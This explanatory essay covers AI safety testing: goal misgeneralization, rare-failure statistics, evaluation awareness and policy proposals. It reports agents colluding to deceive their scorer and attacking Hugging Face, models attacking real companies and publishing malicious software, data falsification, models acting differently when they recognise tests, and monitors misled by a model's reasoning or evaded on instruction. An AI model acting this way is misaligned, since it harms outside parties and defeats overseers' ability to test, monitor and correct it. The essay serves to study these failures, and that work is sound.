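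This suggests training on the intended goal while varying anything that might stand in for it. The remedy works in CoinRun, where the agent ran past the coin less often as Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving the coin within the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained only with the coin at the end, then learned to pursue it by practising on the changed levels without further reward information.

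But a tester has to think of moving the coin. Suppose 20 features of the training conditions never change. Testing a change to each feature takes 20 tests, and testing every pair of changes takes another 190, but testing every combination takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million. The intended goal is also much harder to state for a language model than for a game. A tester has no simple count, like the number of coins collected, for whether a model will "finish the task, but only by means the user would accept."

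Language models can learn bad behaviour in one setting and show it in very different ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to code. In September 2026 Anthropic described a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it deliberately trained to "reward hack", meaning to score well without doing the task as intended. This version attacked a simulated outside company in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's ordinary models never did. Neither case is strictly goal misgeneralisation, because the training itself rewarded bad behaviour. But in both, a test limited to the kind of task used in training would have missed the worst results.

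Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Anthropic also trains models on tasks that it has made impossible, and rewards them only for accepting failure. It tested whether this reduces what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model distorts the evidence to justify carrying on. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, an experimental version of Claude Mythos 5 with more of this training scored 2.8 on average, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Like moving the coin in the game, the training separates completing the task from doing what the developers want. Anthropic had left an early form of it out of the released model, partly because it seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers leaving it out a mistake.

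### Failures too rare to find

A CoinRun agent fails often once the coin moves, so a few levels are enough to reveal the problem. A catastrophic failure could be far rarer. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and finds no failures, and people then use the system 100 million times a day. By the 3/*n* bound explained earlier, the number of daily failures could still be as high as:

(3 / 10,000) × 100,000,000 = 30,000

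This is an upper limit, so the true number could be zero, and most failures would probably be harmless. But lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure for every new version of the system. At a hypothetical ten cents a test, that would cost $30 million per version.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent and that the tests resemble real use. If failures share a trigger, such as a particular date or a faulty update, an average of 30,000 failures a day could mean none for a year and then 11 million in a single day, which would be much harder for society to absorb than the same number spread evenly over the year.

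Published tests of current models are large, but not large enough to avoid this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company reran 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, a category that includes disabling monitoring systems and deleting stored data without permission. It flagged none at the highest level, which covers actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Finding none in 54,218 runs is still consistent with a rate of up to about 5,500 such actions per 100 million tasks. This upper limit applies only to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, and the company cautions that public use may differ.

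Smaller tests can easily miss a real problem. The same document describes a simulated research task, run by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. The rate is still much lower than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified data in 36 of 100 runs.

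A developer that can't run enough tests can support its claim with other kinds of evidence. In a safety case, a method used in industries such as nuclear power, the developer writes a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and links every claim to evidence. That evidence includes test results and may include limits on what the system can reach. Suppose a failure does serious harm only if a separate barrier also fails, and the barrier lets through one failure in 10,000. If the system and the barrier fail independently, the ceiling on harmful failures drops from 30,000 a day to three.

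Formal proofs can cover cases that nobody has tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes count as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. It seems achievable to prove that the hospital's database software never deletes a record without keeping a copy. But proving that the agent will never cause serious harm would require an accurate model of the hospital, its staff and anyone else the agent might affect, and no such model exists.

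Even a good safety case cannot support an extremely low figure, because the argument itself might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point in 2010 about risks from physics experiments. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then:

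0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>

That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the safety case's estimate of one in a billion. Refining that estimate to one in a trillion would change the overall risk almost not at all, but a second, independent barrier or a hostile review of the argument could help a great deal.

### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in real use. Many language models can now tell the two apart, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model did best.

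Li and colleagues asked the question directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. Other measurements record what a model does without being asked. OpenAI reports how often GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure for Claude Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic obtained by examining the model's internal computations.

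| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for telling tests from real use, when asked | 12 models | 0.76–0.89 |
| Runs in Apollo's tests whose reasoning mentions a test | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% at high effort, 50.6% at maximum |
| The same, in reruns of OpenAI employees' coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| The same, in the employees' original sessions | Several | 0.76% |
| Audits in which internal signs tie awareness to a choice the model made | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

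The last figure was between 32% and 36% for three slightly older Anthropic models. Shares based on a model's written reasoning are minimums, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

How much this matters depends on what a model does with the knowledge. If it recognises a share *q* of the tests, then:

measured failure rate = *q* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when it does not)

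In an invented example, a model recognises 80% of tests. It never misbehaves in those and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, so the tests show a failure rate of 1%, although the rate in real use is 5%. A different model also recognises 80% of tests, but treats those as a game in which nothing matters. It misbehaves in 10% of them and 1% of the others, so the tests show a failure rate of 8.2%, although the rate in real use is 1%. Without knowing how often a model misbehaves in both recognised and unrecognised tests, nobody can tell whether a published result understates or overstates its failure rate in real use.

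There is evidence that safety tests can both understate and overstate how safely a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

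*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the opposite kind of gap, in a small experiment that its author calls "very tentative". Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without a notice that it was being tested, but in only 7% with a one-line notice that it was in a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%. These results do not necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the notice partly revealed the test's purpose by mentioning behaviour.

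Some tests have already lost most of their value because of evaluation awareness. Anthropic said it withheld full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised all three scenarios and its behaviour might not be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason. Tests of ability are also affected. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified a web-research benchmark and obtained its hidden answers, so its score no longer measured research skill alone.

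The disagreement over GPT-6 Astra shows how hard such results are to interpret. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult cybersecurity tasks with a forbidden shortcut available. GPT-5.6 Sol made a serious attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never tried it. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. That is a good reason to doubt Astra's zero rate, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, since OpenAI reports that Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built and still tried the shortcut. Apollo, which ran its own tests of Astra, is more cautious than either side and concludes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

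The most direct remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's reruns of real coding tasks prompted far less suspicion than Apollo's artificial scenarios, though still about 13 times as much as the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the models' stated awareness of being tested does not explain the improvement. Another approach is to remove the clues that reveal a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports a method that changed small models' behaviour on 70.58% of 200 prompts they had readily recognised as tests. As its title suggests, larger models rely less on telltale phrases and more on the whole situation, which is much harder to disguise.

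Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could reveal when a model recognizes a test but does not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that a simple statistical probe could separate test prompts from real ones inside all six models it studied, with an AUC above 0.7. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers suppressed the internal signals of this awareness and changed how models behaved on safety tests. This approach comes closest to measuring the missing rate in the formula above, but it requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers usually depend on the developer to do it.

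### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most tests examine one copy of a model at a time, but some harm appears only when many copies interact. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimated that about 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the permitted way.

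*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, then found a way to exchange messages. Over several days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned work to one another, and looked for ways to deceive the program that would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the group. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

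The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out that it misled them. The basic sequence of events seems reliable because they could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

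A test of single agents could hardly have predicted this. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a 0.1% chance of setting up a message board, and that most agents that find one join in. A test of ten isolated agents has about a 1% chance of producing a board, but a run with 1,200 agents has about a 70% chance, since 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup> ≈ 0.70. The investigators also thought that the agents achieved things together that one agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone, even if it ran for a long time. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

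### Anthropic's four incidents

The four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 each involved models working alone. In each, an outside partner had built a cybersecurity exercise with a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. All the incidents, including OpenAI's, can be assessed against the European guidelines' requirement on robustness and safety.

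| System | What happened | Clause most clearly breached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | They cooperated to cheat and attacked an outside company | Behaving reliably as intended |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed | Preventing unacceptable harm |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name | Accuracy, meaning correct judgements and decisions |
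| An internal research model | It mistook the real internet for a copy, broke into an outside system, and stopped when it realised its error | Reliability in a range of situations |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task, and broke into outside systems | A fallback plan |

The requirement's wording is broad enough to cover all five cases, whether or not it was written with rogue agents in mind, but it fits some of them awkwardly. Under the security clause, a system should withstand attack, so on a literal reading Hugging Face, the victim, fell short of it. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, which is roughly what a fallback plan should make a system do. The exercise gave it no way to stop, so the people who built the exercise breached the fallback clause at least as much as the model did.

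The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck rather than a safety success. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed down only about 5.5% of the time. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Clearer evidence barely changed its actions, and it stood down only when the proof was unambiguous.

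Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested the model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Ten runs of that test before release would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The failure was therefore common under a condition that nobody had included in the domain, rather than rare in the sense of the 3/*n* bound.

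The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in 31% and 33% of runs, but only when their reasoning treated the situation as fake, which in this test it was. The automated tester was also trying to provoke this behavior, so these rates may be a poor guide to ordinary use.

In the documentation for its next models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain. Raising the estimate was sensible, though neither term has a stated probability. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. The incidents are better evidence that developers can overlook serious failures than that those failures will become much worse.

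Developers can test more than a single agent in isolation. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test in which an agent comes across a message board full of improper instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and never followed the instructions. The test is useful, but its messages are written in advance, so it cannot reproduce what 1,200 agents might invent together. METR therefore wants companies to learn from real incidents too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

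### Harm that accumulates

Society as a whole is an even larger unit. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, the risk of a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

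Product requirements are poorly suited to this risk because each product can stay within its own tolerance. Suppose each of 100 AI products reduces the share of people who believe official emergency warnings by 1% of its current level. No assessor would reject a product for so small an effect. Together, the products reduce the share to 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of what it was. If 80% of people believed such warnings at the start, fewer than 30% do at the end. (The example is invented.)

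Kasirzadeh's account is plausible but much harder to test than a claim about one system, because institutions weaken for many reasons and useful AI products may strengthen them at the same time. If every harm from AI counts as a contribution to existential risk, the account also doesn't show which harms to reduce first. It becomes more useful when researchers specify a pathway, such as from fake emergency messages to ignored evacuation orders, and measure each step. Governments could then limit the total effect, as they do for pollution from many factories, instead of relying on a separate limit for each product.

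### What robustness research contributes

Robustness research was part of the work on catastrophic risk well before these incidents. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Its robustness category covers both deliberate attacks and extremely rare events. On this view, robustness is one of several necessary properties and should not be expected to guard against catastrophe alone.

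Robustness testing may be most useful for protecting other safeguards. A developer usually uses a scoring program to train a language model and another model to monitor it. Both can make mistakes, and a capable model may learn to exploit those mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore argue that scoring programs need to withstand attack. Here the scoring program is the target, like the X-ray classifier, and the model being trained is the attacker.

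When Anthropic investigated the Mythos 5 incident, it ran one of its monitors on the record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 was apparently not trying to fool a monitor, so a model that was trying might evade one even more often. A robustness test for the monitor would vary the explanation that comes with a harmful action and require the flag rate to stay stable.

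OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers instructed it to, and that its written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in most tests, but OpenAI was less likely to catch it if it did break one. A requirement that measured only rule-breaking would show the improvement in safety but not the decline in oversight.

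Other robustness work has more familiar benefits. Resistance to attack makes it harder for a criminal to take control of a capable agent, and methods that detect distribution shift could alert operators when an agent enters untested conditions. The same progress can increase the danger from a system with the wrong goal, because accidents are less likely to stop a more robust system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coped well with obstacles, and less persistent agents would have done less damage.

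### Proposals to extend the requirement

Several groups have proposed adding catastrophic risk to the frameworks for trustworthy AI. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), written while NIST's framework was still in draft, recommends that developers consider unintended uses and misuses, include factors that could lead to catastrophe in their risk assessments, and report what they find. Developers can do this within their existing procedures, but they can also list a catastrophic risk without having any reliable way to estimate it.

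The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a research agenda that followed a 2025 conference with researchers from countries including the United States and China. It divides the research into developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release. Robustness belongs mostly to the first area. The agenda calls for research on how to notice and intervene when developers fail to build a trustworthy system, on the assumption that this will sometimes happen. The incidents of 2026 seem to support that assumption.

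Li and colleagues suggest that developers publish a measure of evaluation awareness next to every safety result, a smaller change that they could adopt immediately. A reader who learned that a model had passed 10,000 tests, but had mentioned in half of them that it was probably being tested, would know to treat that result cautiously. cheema wants Anthropic to go further and estimate how much, and in which direction, awareness changes a model's behaviour. This estimate would be more useful, because a high rate of awareness is harmless if the model behaves the same way regardless.

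Testing is hardest for a system that changes itself, a case the Expert Group's 2018 draft described as a distant concern. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend the usual requirements, including safety, security and human oversight, to systems that revise their own tools, memories and methods of improvement. They warn that such revisions can invalidate earlier test results. In one experiment they describe, a flawed benchmark led a system to adopt an insecure programming habit. Its successors inherited the habit and still had it after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

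Pu and colleagues therefore want developers to test successive versions and check whether safety constraints, as well as abilities, survive each revision. If the hospital's records agent could rewrite its own procedures, a shutdown test from Monday might not apply to the version running on Friday. The hospital would have to repeat the test after each significant revision and prevent the agent from changing the test.
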